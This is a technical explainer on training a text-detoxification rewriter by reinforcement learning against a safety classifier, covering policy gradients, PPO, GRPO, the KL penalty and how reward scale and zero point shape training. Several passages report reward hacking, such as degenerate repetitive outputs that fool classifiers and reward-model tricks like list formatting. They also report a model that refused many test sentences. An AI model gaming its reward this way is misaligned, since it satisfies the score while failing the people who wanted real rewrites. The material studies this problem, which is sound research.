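# Training a text rewriter against a safety classifier: the reward, its zero point and the KL penalty

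## The rewriter, the safety classifier and the training loop

Text detoxification is the task of turning an abusive text into a civil one that still makes the same point. A language model, called the rewriter, can learn this task by reinforcement learning. The rewriter generates a new version of a text, a second model called the safety classifier rates how safe that version is, and an update to the rewriter's weights makes highly rated versions more likely. The classifier's rating is the safe-class probability, s, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that the text is safe (or non-toxic, or appropriate, depending on the labels used to train the classifier).

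The score only approximates what people want from a rewrite, and hard training on it tends to produce rewrites that score well without being what people want. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) requires a detoxified text to have a neutral style, keep as much of the meaningful content as possible, and be at least as fluent as the original. A rewrite can score well on a safety classifier without meeting all three conditions. A faithful rewrite of the comment "That idiot of a mayor has shut the damn library again" would be "The mayor has shut the library again, and I think that is a mistake." The sentence "The library is a pleasant place to spend an afternoon" is also safe, but it omits the complaint. The string "library library thank you thank you library" is degenerate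 text, meaning repetitive, ungrammatical output that no reader could use. A classifier might score these rewrites 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The figures are invented, but the order is plausible because only the faithful version criticises anybody.

Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that a weighted sum of safety, similarity and fluency can still give an acceptable total to a rewrite that has changed the subject, because good scores for safety and fluency make up for a bad one for similarity. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, measured the trade-off between safety and similarity. DetoxLLM, which was trained on ChatGPT's rewrites, got 95% of its outputs past a toxicity classifier but scored only 59 out of 100 for similarity to the source. YOPO, which made more cautious edits, scored 89 for similarity and got 82% of its outputs past the classifier.

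People sometimes value appropriateness over similarity to the original. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) studied rewrites of whole forum arguments, where the content itself may be the problem. Their human judges preferred the more appropriate rewrites even when these kept less of the original.

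### Why reinforcement learning

The obvious way to train a rewriter is supervised learning, in which it learns to imitate good rewrites of toxic sentences. This requires pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites, which people have to write. Logacheva, Dale and colleagues (2022) collected paraphrases for over 10,000 toxic English sentences in a dataset called ParaDetox, which *GPT-DETOX* (2024) counts as 11,939 training pairs and 671 test pairs. The same paper puts APPDIA, a set of Reddit comments with rewrites by sociolinguists, at close to 2,000 pairs. Many toxic sentences have no civil version. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports that only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German comments could be detoxified.

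Toxic text is much easier to find than pairs of toxic text and rewrites, and reinforcement learning needs only the toxic text and a scorer. Ziegenbein and colleagues had no pairs for their task, so they trained on about 35,500 arguments that a classifier had marked as inappropriate.

The scarcity argument has weakened because language models can now write the pairs themselves, which is how *SynthDetoxM* (2025) built a multilingual set. Yu and colleagues object that ChatGPT tends to recast the whole sentence and lose some of its meaning, though their complaint concerns the DetoxLLM data and may not hold for newer models. Their results also suggest that reinforcement learning works best after supervised training on some pairs. On a joint score, the product of non-toxicity, similarity and grammatical acceptability, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 52.7 with reinforcement learning alone,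 65.4 with supervised training on all the pairs, and 69.6 with supervised training on a filtered fifth of the pairs followed by reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone refused to answer on 99 of the 671 test sentences.

A second reason, which better data will not remove, is that the classifier's gradient cannot pass back through the rewriter's random draws. The rewriter produces text by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from its own probabilities, and the classifier reads the finished text. A tiny change in the rewriter's weights shifts the probabilities a little, but a token already drawn either stays the same or becomes a different token. So even though the classifier is a neural network, its gradient cannot be used to calculate how s changes with the rewriter's weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it uses only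 the score.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning terms, the rewriter is a policy π, a probability distribution over output texts. Given a source text x, it writes y with probability π(y|x). The base model, π0, is a frozen copy of the rewriter from before training.

A training step starts with a source text, for which the policy samples a rewrite. The classifier scores the rewrite, and the score becomes a reward r. (It may be s itself or some function of s, a choice with consequences of its own.) The training program then subtracts a baseline b, roughly the reward one would have expected for this source text. The difference r − b is the advantage. Finally the program changes the weights along the policy gradient:

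E[(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(y|x) makes the text y more probable. The update moves them in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. E is the average over the texts that the policy samples.

The formula comes from taking the gradient of the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y|x)·r over all possible texts. The gradient is the sum of r·∇π(y|x). Since ∇π equals π·∇log π, this sum is an average of r·∇log π over the policy's own samples, so it can be estimated by sampling. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the average, provided b does not depend on the particular text drawn, because probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and b multiplies that zero. The baseline does change the noise in the estimate. If every reward lies between 0.9 and 1, then without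 a baseline each sampled text gets an upward push of about the same size, and it takes a very large number of samples to detect the small differences that matter.

Most current work uses one of two refinements of this gradient. One is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from the text written so far. The value model provides the baseline and allows a separate advantage for each token. PPO also limits how much a single batch of samples can change the policy. It divides a token's new probability by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clips this ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, raising it past 0.12 on that batch doesn't increase the objective any further.

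GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of rewrites for the same source text, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rewrite's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rewrite gets the same advantage. Yu and colleagues sampled four rewrites per sentence. GRPO was first used on tasks with right and wrong answers, but as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues, it works just as well with a graded score.

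Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in score almost as much weight as a large one. Suppose the group consists of the three library rewrites and a fourth in which the insult survives, with s = 0.30. The mean is 0.79, and the advantages are 0.39 for the faithful version, 0.63 for the off-topic one, 0.70 for the degenerate one and −1.72 for the insult. The update mostly moves the policy away from the insult, as it should. Now suppose that later in training the insults have disappeared, and the fourth rewrite is another harmless off-topic sentence with s = 0.97. The faithful version still scores 0.90, only a few hundredths below the others, but its advantage is now −1.68, almost as low as the insult's was. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why their model's final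 result was slightly worse when they first gave it supervised training on more than a fifth of the pairs.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits a single step, and a long run of small steps can still end up anywhere. To limit the total distance, one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = E[log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))]

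The average is over texts that the policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The training objective then becomes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of each nat. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) writes out the GRPO version, in which the ratio compares the policy with its own previous state while the KL term compares it with the starting model. The two are easy to mix up, and Yu and colleagues in fact print the clipped ratio with the base model in the denominator.

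As a numerical example, suppose the three library rewrites are the only texts a rewriter can produce, and the reward is s. The base model writes the faithful version 60% of the time, the off-topic one 39% and the degenerate one 1%. The table compares the base model with two policies that training might produce.

| | Faithful / off-topic / degenerate | Mean s | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
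|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% / 39% / 1% | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Mostly faithful policy | 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.907 | 0.23 | 0.884 | 0.905 |
| Half-degenerate policy | 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.966 | 1.66 | 0.800 | 0.949 |

For the half-degenerate policy the sum is 0.2·log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.39) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.01), which is −0.22 − 0.08 + 1.96. The last term is by far the largest. Moving probability onto a text that the base model almost never writes increases the divergence much more than shifting it between two texts that the base model writes often, so the penalty works against gibberish in particular.

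At β = 0.1 the half-degenerate policy has the worst objective of the three. At β = 0.01 it has the best, because the penalty is then smaller than the gain in s. It overtakes the base model when β falls below about 0.023. The mostly faithful policy, which is the rewriter we would want, has a worse objective than the base model at both settings. No part of the objective measures meaning; the classifier scores the off-topic text slightly better, and the penalty is smallest for policies close to the base model.

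Researchers who train rewriters therefore tend to reward preserving meaning as well. Yu and colleagues add the similarity between source and rewrite to a multiple of the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, while Ziegenbein and colleagues take a weighted average of similarity and appropriateness. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes a rewriter that makes sentences harder to translate. Faithfulness is not one of its goals, but it also has a similarity reward, solely to guard against degenerate strategies.

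### Proxy reward and true objective

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It stands in for the true objective, which here is roughly a rewrite that a sensible reader would accept as civil, readable and still the writer's own point. Adding a similarity term may bring the proxy closer to the true objective, but the similarity model also makes errors. The measures that researchers use for the final evaluation are proxies too. For example, the human-written reference rewrites get 65.4 on Yu and colleagues' joint score, which is lower than several of the automated systems.

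Early in training, the proxy reward and the true objective usually rise together. Removing an insult improves both s and the text. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still improves the true objective. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the policy gets a high proxy reward through the scorer's errors, as with the thank-yous in the library example. A policy can over-optimise less blatantly, for instance by making every rewrite a little blander than it needs to be.

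Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported a case of reward hacking in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a language model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward was the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), that a text was a positive review, as estimated by a classifier of Amazon reviews. With no KL penalty, one continuation read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty prevented this gibberish, but the classifier's score was still not a good measure of the quality of fiction. Human judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to a penalised model trained on this classifier in 77% of cases.

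### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to write melodies and tried to improve it with rules from a composition textbook. Because they knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music, they froze a copy of the network and trained another to maximise E[r]/c − KL, where KL is the divergence from the frozen copy. Multiplying by c gives the present-day objective, with c in place of β.

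Their comparison with plain reinforcement learning is an early measurement of what the penalty prevents. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65. That is a probability of about 0.026 per note, or roughly what random choice among the 38 options would give. The networks that kept the frozen copy in their objective stayed well above this, and listeners rated their melodies as more pleasing than the original network's. (The rules-only network does not seem to have taken part in the listening test, so the test cannot tell us how much of the improvement was due to the penalty.)

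A second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, ran into reward hacking. The model could score well by writing the single letter N again and again, or a very long chain of carbon atoms. The fix in this case was to change the reward to penalize strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to the fine-tuning of large language models, in their case the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They subtracted β·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), which on average is β times the KL divergence, from the reward of each sampled text and optimised the result with PPO. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In the story task, the penalty was also part of the task definition, since they asked the human judges only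 about style and relied on the penalty for coherence and staying on topic.

The same penalised reward was soon used for rewriting. Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a model that paraphrases customer-service replies, because they found paired examples too expensive to collect. Ziegenbein and colleagues used it to rewrite inappropriate arguments. The standard explanation of the KL penalty's purpose has hardly changed since. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) still describes it as a way to avoid deviating too far from the pretrained model, and despite its title only proposes relaxing the penalty where that model is uncertain.

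In the 2019 work, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible ratings while still writing natural English. The human judges had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

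## Turning the classifier's output into a reward, and where to put its zero

Engineers usually turn a safety classifier's output into a reward in one of four forms: the safe-class probability s, its logarithm log s, the log-odds log(s/(1 − s)), or a hard label, which is 1 if s exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and 0 otherwise. None of these decreases as s rises, so no two of them rank a pair of texts in opposite orders, though the hard label often gives both texts the same reward. The forms differ in how much the reward changes for a given increase in s.

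| Change in s | Gain in s | Gain in log s | Gain in log-odds | Gain in hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 |

On the log-odds scale, raising s from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the reward, although no reader could tell the two texts apart. That is nearly twice the reward for turning a probably abusive text (0.40) into a probably civil one (0.90). The other three scales add almost nothing for the change from 0.99 to 0.9999.

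Both logarithmic scales do have an advantage at the bottom of the range. A rewrite that moves a vicious comment from 0.01 to 0.10 is still unsafe, but it is a step in the right direction. Both scales reward that step substantially, whereas s rises by only 0.09 and the hard label doesn't change. Of the four, only log s is steep near 0 and much flatter near 1. However, it has no lower limit, so one rewrite with s = 0.000001 gets −13.8 and can outweigh the rest of its batch.

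The choice of scale also decides how strong the KL penalty has to be. In the library example, the policy that wrote gibberish half the time beat the base model once β fell below about 0.023, with s as the reward. With log-odds as the reward, the same policy wins at any β below about 0.64. A coefficient copied from a project that used one scale may be useless on another. (An unbounded reward can also defeat the penalty through rare texts with enormous scores.)

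In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compared two replies, one with a 0.99 probability of being good and the other with 0.999. With β = 1 and log-odds as the reward, the best policy multiplies the probability of the second reply relative to the first by 10. With the logarithm of the probability of being good as the reward, the factor is 1.01. They doubt that a learned scorer can reliably tell two such replies apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

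### Adding or subtracting a constant

Since s is never negative, using it as the reward gives even an abusive rewrite a small positive reward. *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example from Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library TRL, aims to give toxic text a negative reward and all other text a positive one. Subtracting 0.5 from s has this effect, and so does using 2s − 1. The log-odds are already zero at s = 0.5. But log s is zero only at s = 1, so it gives practically every text a negative reward.

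It is natural to think that the sign matters a great deal, because a positive reward makes the sampled text more likely. On average it makes no difference. If r becomes r + c, the expected gradient becomes

E[(r + c) ∇log π] = E[r ∇log π] + c·E[∇log π]

and the last average is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged. The KL penalty doesn't alter this. The objective becomes E[r] + c − β·KL, which is higher by c for every policy, so whichever policy was best before is still the best. The constant can even differ from one source text to the next, because the probabilities add up to one for each source text separately.

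Rescaling is another matter. The reward 2s − 1 is twice s − 0.5, and

2E[s] − 1 − β·KL = 2(E[s] − (β/2)·KL) − 1

so an engineer who switches from s to 2s − 1 and leaves β alone has halved the penalty. In the library example the gibberish policy would now overtake the base model at β = 0.046 instead of 0.023.

The same algebra applies to hard labels. *AGPO* (2026) describes Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a correct answer +λ and an incorrect one −1, with λ meant to balance learning from successes against learning from failures. This reward equals (1 + λ) times the 0/1 label, minus 1, so on fresh samples changing λ among positive values changes only the length of the expected gradient, not its direction. Any other effect of λ must come from noise or from one of the exceptions below.

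Shifting the reward's zero does change how noisy the gradient is. Suppose a rewriter can produce only two outputs, A with s = 0.9 and B with s = 0.4, and currently writes each half the time. Its preference depends on a logit for A, a number that makes A more likely and B less likely as it increases. The gradient on this logit is 0.5 times the reward when the rewriter samples A and −0.5 times the reward when it samples B.

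| Subtracted from s | Gradient from sampling A | Gradient from sampling B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
| 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

Without a shift, sampling B makes B more likely. Training still works because sampling A makes A more likely by a larger amount and the two outputs come up equally often, but a run of Bs will set the policy back. If we subtract 0.5 from the reward, sampling B makes B less likely, so every sample moves the policy in the right direction. Reducing the standard error of the average update to a tenth of the mean takes 676 samples without the shift and 36 with it.

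The best number to subtract here is the mean reward, 0.65, but the mean changes during training. Suppose A later scores 0.99 and B 0.90. The mean gradient is then 0.0225, and with the zero point at 0.5, the standard deviation of a single sample is about ten times that. So a fixed zero at 0.5 helps most while the policy's scores are spread around 0.5, and a good base model may already score above that range before training starts. This is why it helps to use a baseline that follows the rewards, such as PPO's value model. Once the value model has learned to predict the rewards, it cancels any constant shift, though a badly placed zero can still add noise in the first few hundred updates, when its predictions are poor.

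### How GRPO cancels the shift

In GRPO, adding a constant c to every reward does not change the advantages, because the group's mean also rises by c. Doubling every reward does not change them either, because it doubles both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation that divides them. The rewards s, s − 0.5 and 2s − 1 therefore give identical advantages. If the program applies the KL penalty separately from this normalisation, using 2s − 1 no longer halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

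With hard labels, the advantages depend only on how many of the rewrites pass. If a group of eight has seven safe rewrites labeled 1 and one unsafe rewrite labeled 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each safe rewrite gets +0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65. Labels of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages. If all eight are safe, every advantage is zero. That wastes the samples, but it also avoids training the policy on tiny score differences between texts that are all acceptable.

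The choice between the four scales still affects the advantages in GRPO, because the scales change the relative sizes of the differences between scores. The following table gives the advantages for the group of four library rewrites, which scored 0.90 (faithful), 0.97 (off-topic), 0.99 (degenerate) and 0.30 (the insult).

| Reward | Faithful | Off-topic | Degenerate | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
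| s | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.70 | −1.72 |
| log s | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 | −1.73 |
| Log-odds | −0.08 | 0.55 | 1.10 | −1.57 |
| Hard label | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

With log-odds as the reward, the update slightly discourages the faithful rewrite, even though the group includes an insult, and it encourages the gibberish twice as strongly as the off-topic sentence. The hard label treats the three safe rewrites alike, and log s gives nearly the same result on this group.

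### When the zero point matters

The proof averages over texts written by the current policy. In practice, training often uses texts from an older copy of the policy, because generating text is slow and engineers want to use each batch for more than one update. This is called off-policy training, and the constant no longer cancels. In the example with outputs A and B, suppose the samples come from the older half-and-half policy, but the current policy writes A 80% of the time. The gradient on A's logit is now 0.2 times the reward when the sample is A and −0.8 times the reward when it is B. With the plain scores, the average is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.07, so the update makes the better output less likely. After subtracting 0.5 from the scores, the average is +0.08.

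Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the final policy that such training produces when it uses the plain policy gradient with a fixed sampling policy μ and a baseline V, and the policy can set the probability of each output freely. As long as V is below the average reward of μ's samples, the final policy is at least as good as μ. It weights each output according to μ(y)·(r(y) − V) and drops the outputs where this value is too low. When V reaches the average, the final policy suddenly narrows, usually to the single output with the highest value. This may not be the output with the highest reward, because a common text with a decent reward can have a higher value of μ(y)·(r(y) − V) than a rare text with an excellent one.

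The library rewrites show how much the final policy can depend on V in off-policy training. Let μ be the base model, which writes the faithful version 60% of the time, the off-topic one 39% and the degenerate one 1%, with an average s of 0.928. With V = 0, their formula gives a final policy of 58%, 41% and 1%, close to μ. With V = 0.90, the faithful version disappears and the off-topic one rises to 97%. With V = 0.928, only the off-topic version is left. In on-policy training, the choice of V would not have changed the final policy.

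A low baseline holds the policy back by acting as a KL penalty towards μ, the policy that wrote the samples. Lowering V by c, which is equivalent to raising every reward by c, adds c times the average of log π(y) over the old samples to the objective. Apart from a constant, this is the same as subtracting c·KL(μ‖π), which has the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual penalty. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly interprets the lowered baseline as a regulariser that makes the policy imitate the responses of its older version.

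Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They drew eight answers per problem from a copy of the model that they refreshed only every 250 steps, and set the baseline to the mean reward of the eight answers plus an offset. All seven runs with an offset of zero eventually collapsed, while seven runs with an offset of −0.1 were stable. Below zero, a higher offset gave better training accuracy, so the best offset was just below zero. A smaller Qwen model behaved the same way. They used no KL penalty and did not correct for stale samples, and they say larger experiments are needed.

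*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), an outside check, reports that the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 on seven sets of mathematics problems, against 46.4 for GRPO. The lowered baseline scored worse than GRPO on three of the seven, all competition problems. The advantage is real but uneven, and it comes from tasks with right and wrong answers, so a text rewriter with a graded score might behave differently.

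The offset also affects groups in which every rewrite is safe. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights for 0/1 labels when the program subtracts the group mean plus an offset and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With seven safe rewrites and one unsafe, an offset of −0.1 changes each safe rewrite's weight from 0.125 to 0.225 and the unsafe one's from −0.875 to −0.775. If all eight are safe, each gets a weight of 0.1 instead of zero. The resulting updates cancel on average when the samples come from the current policy, but when they come from an older version, the updates pull the policy back towards its earlier texts.

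PPO and GRPO usually reuse each batch a few times, which makes them slightly off-policy, but weighting each token by the probability ratio makes the constant cancel again, exactly until clipping begins. Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. A positive advantage stops affecting the update when the ratio rises above 1.2, and a negative one when it falls below 0.8. A shift that turns B's advantage from positive to negative therefore changes which limit applies to B. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training without the ratio. Advantages that add up to zero are meant to balance the pushes in the two directions, but if the current policy gives the good and bad responses very different log-probabilities, one side can dominate the loss and make training unstable.

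With a KL penalty in the objective, choosing the right baseline is another way to make off-policy training sound. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that an update without weights for whole texts can leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the baseline equals the highest average penalised reward that any policy can achieve for that source text. At the optimum, subtracting β·log(π/π0) from the reward gives the same value for every text, so the mean of these penalised rewards over a group is the right baseline, whichever policy wrote the group. A fixed zero at s = 0.5 would generally be wrong. Cao, Yuan and Xie also show that deliberately shifting the baseline further acts as pessimism, meaning caution about texts that the data barely cover, and this lets them prove a performance guarantee from samples that cover only the good policies well.

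Shifting the reward by a constant also matters when the shift applies to only some outputs. Suppose the program gives a fixed reward of 0 to an empty or malformed rewrite. If the reward for other rewrites is s, 0 is the lowest possible reward. If it is s − 0.5, 0 is higher than the −0.2 that a rewrite with s = 0.3 receives, and the policy may learn to return empty rewrites when the source text is difficult. If it is log s, every real text has a negative reward, so an empty rewrite would get the highest reward.

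Subtracting a fixed amount from the classifier's score, instead of replacing the score, avoids this. TRL does this for texts that the policy fails to finish within the length limit. The setting is called the "missing EOS penalty" in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, where the example commands set it to 1.0. EOS is the token that ends a text. Unfinished texts need some penalty because the classifier may approve a rewrite that stops just before the insult. The effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the reward but not on its zero point. On the probability scale, a deduction of 1.0 is as large as the whole range of rewards. In log-odds, it is only about the difference between s = 0.96 and s = 0.90, and a fluent rewrite that runs past the limit could easily make up for it.

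Discounting is another exception. Some implementations multiply the final reward by a factor γ, slightly below one, for each token that comes before it. With γ = 0.999, the reward keeps 98% of its value after 20 tokens and 90% after 100. If two rewrites of these lengths both have s = 0.8, using s as the reward gives discounted values of 0.78 and 0.72, which favors the shorter rewrite, while using s − 1 gives −0.196 and −0.181, which favors the longer one. TRL sets γ to 1 by default, which removes the effect.

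Shifting the zero causes worse problems when the reward is a product. An engineer who wants rewrites to be both safe and faithful may multiply s by a similarity score m between 0 and 1. If s − 0.5 replaces s, higher similarity lowers the reward of any rewrite with s below 0.5. If m is also shifted by 0.5, a rewrite that is neither safe nor faithful (s = m = 0.1) gets −0.4 × −0.4 = 0.16, the same reward as one that is both (s = m = 0.9).

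Adding log s and log m is a safer way to combine the two. The sum equals the logarithm of their product, and a constant added to either term is harmless. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of sum because it corresponds to a logical "and". If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the sum is the log-probability that a text is good in both respects. They compare a reply that scores 0.9 on both properties with one that scores 0.45 and 0.99. The two replies have the same total log-odds, but their products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced reply scores higher when the logarithms are added. For a rewriter, this would reduce the problem that *AMEND* raised, in which good safety makes up for a changed subject.

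Finally, the position of the zero matters if you shift the reward before applying a nonlinear function, such as a cap. For example, capping the log-odds at 5 flattens the reward above 5, but subtracting 3 before applying the same cap flattens it only where the original log-odds exceed 8. Two studies of reward design depend on this effect.

### Centred and bounded rewards

Both studies trained assistants with a reward model, a network trained on pairs of replies to predict which one people prefer. Only the differences between its scores for the same prompt matter. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so the raw zero is arbitrary.

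Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a reference score and then took the logarithm of a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that turns log-odds into a probability. Their reward is log σ(r − r_ref). It rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens out above it. For a classifier trained on good/bad labels, as safety classifiers are, r is the log-odds, no reference is necessary, and the formula reduces to log s. (Under a KL penalty with β = 1, this makes the best policy the base model conditioned on the text being good.)

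They fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the scores of the base model's own replies. They repeated the training with many KL coefficients to compare policies at the same distance from the base model. At every distance, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two tricks that the raw reward had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

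They also tested the two halves of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, as expected from the proof above. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference did worse than the raw reward, because the curve flattened at an arbitrary point.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bounded the reward at both ends by leaving out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(r − r_ref), where r is the new reply's score and r_ref is the score of a reply from the base model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new reply to the base model's. They argue that a reward should be bounded because very large rewards are hard for PPO's value model to predict. They also argue that it should rise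 steeply at first and then level off, because reward hacking occurs at high scores. In their data, this estimate matched the verdicts of a separate judge model up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

For their main comparison, they trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). The table gives some of the results after one pass through the data. The win rate is against the base model, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

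| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred (the method of Wang and colleagues) | 47.6 | 4.82 |
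| Sigmoid, centred (PAR) | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model's output. A request for help with slides on aerospace electronics got a reply about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Subtracting the running mean from the reward did not help, which again fits the proof.

The table is weaker evidence for the shape of the reward than it seems. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is also only a shift and a change of scale, yet it did almost as well as PAR. Dividing by the full range of scores gives much smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation, so the same β makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. PAR's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, have the same effect. When Fu and colleagues kept the raw score and raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the win rate also improved. Some of PAR's lead may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty,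 and only a comparison over many values of β, like that of Wang and colleagues, could separate this from the effect of the reward's shape. Fu and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either, because it bounds the variance of the discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million for their γ of 0.999.

The evidence for centring is better, because the centred and uncentred sigmoids have the same bounds. The uncentred sigmoid did substantially worse, and one reference reply per prompt was enough to get the benefit of centring.

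The benefits also depended on the algorithm and the model. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no value model to destabilize. With Llama 3.1 8B, it slowed the decline in win rate, which ended at about 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the raw score. With Qwen3 4B, the raw score did slightly better. Fu and colleagues say that PAR hardly raises a run's best win rate. It mostly keeps the win rate high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

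It's doubtful whether centring would help a text rewriter in the same way. A reward model needs a reference because its zero is arbitrary, but a safety classifier's score has a fixed meaning, and s is already a bounded sigmoid of the log-odds. Suppose the base model's rewrite has s = 0.9. Improving it to 0.99 raises the reward by 0.09 if the reward is s, but by 0.42 if PAR is applied to the log-odds, because centring puts the steepest part of the curve where the policy starts. This would speed up learning if the base model writes mostly unsafe text, but if its text is already fairly safe, centring brings back some of the excessive reward for confidence that made the log-odds a poor choice.

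### The TRL recipe

Hugging Face's detoxification example trains text generators rather than rewriters. The policy continues the opening of a passage, and a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier with the classes "neutral" and "toxic" scores the continuation. As the reward, the developers tried the probability of "neutral" (which is s), the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit for "neutral". They chose the logit because training converged more smoothly with it, though they give no figures for the comparison.

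The recipe's reward is the raw neutral logit, which differs slightly from the log-odds. The classifier outputs one logit for each class, and the log-odds are the neutral logit minus the toxic one. If both logits rise by 3, s stays the same but the reward rises by 3. In principle, then, the policy could earn reward by finding texts that raise both logits, and a positive reward does not guarantee that s is above 0.5. The problem is probably small in practice, because ordinary classifier training pushes the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. They therefore tend to end up roughly equal and opposite, which makes the neutral logit about half the log-odds. The neutral logit also has the main drawback of the log-odds, which is that it keeps rising long after the text is safe enough.

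Convergence may have been smoother because the logit still varied when s barely did. The untrained models were seldom toxic, with average toxicity scores of 0.008 to 0.02 on a sample of prompts, so s was nearly always close to 1. The developers also addressed the shortage of signal more directly by training only on prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3.

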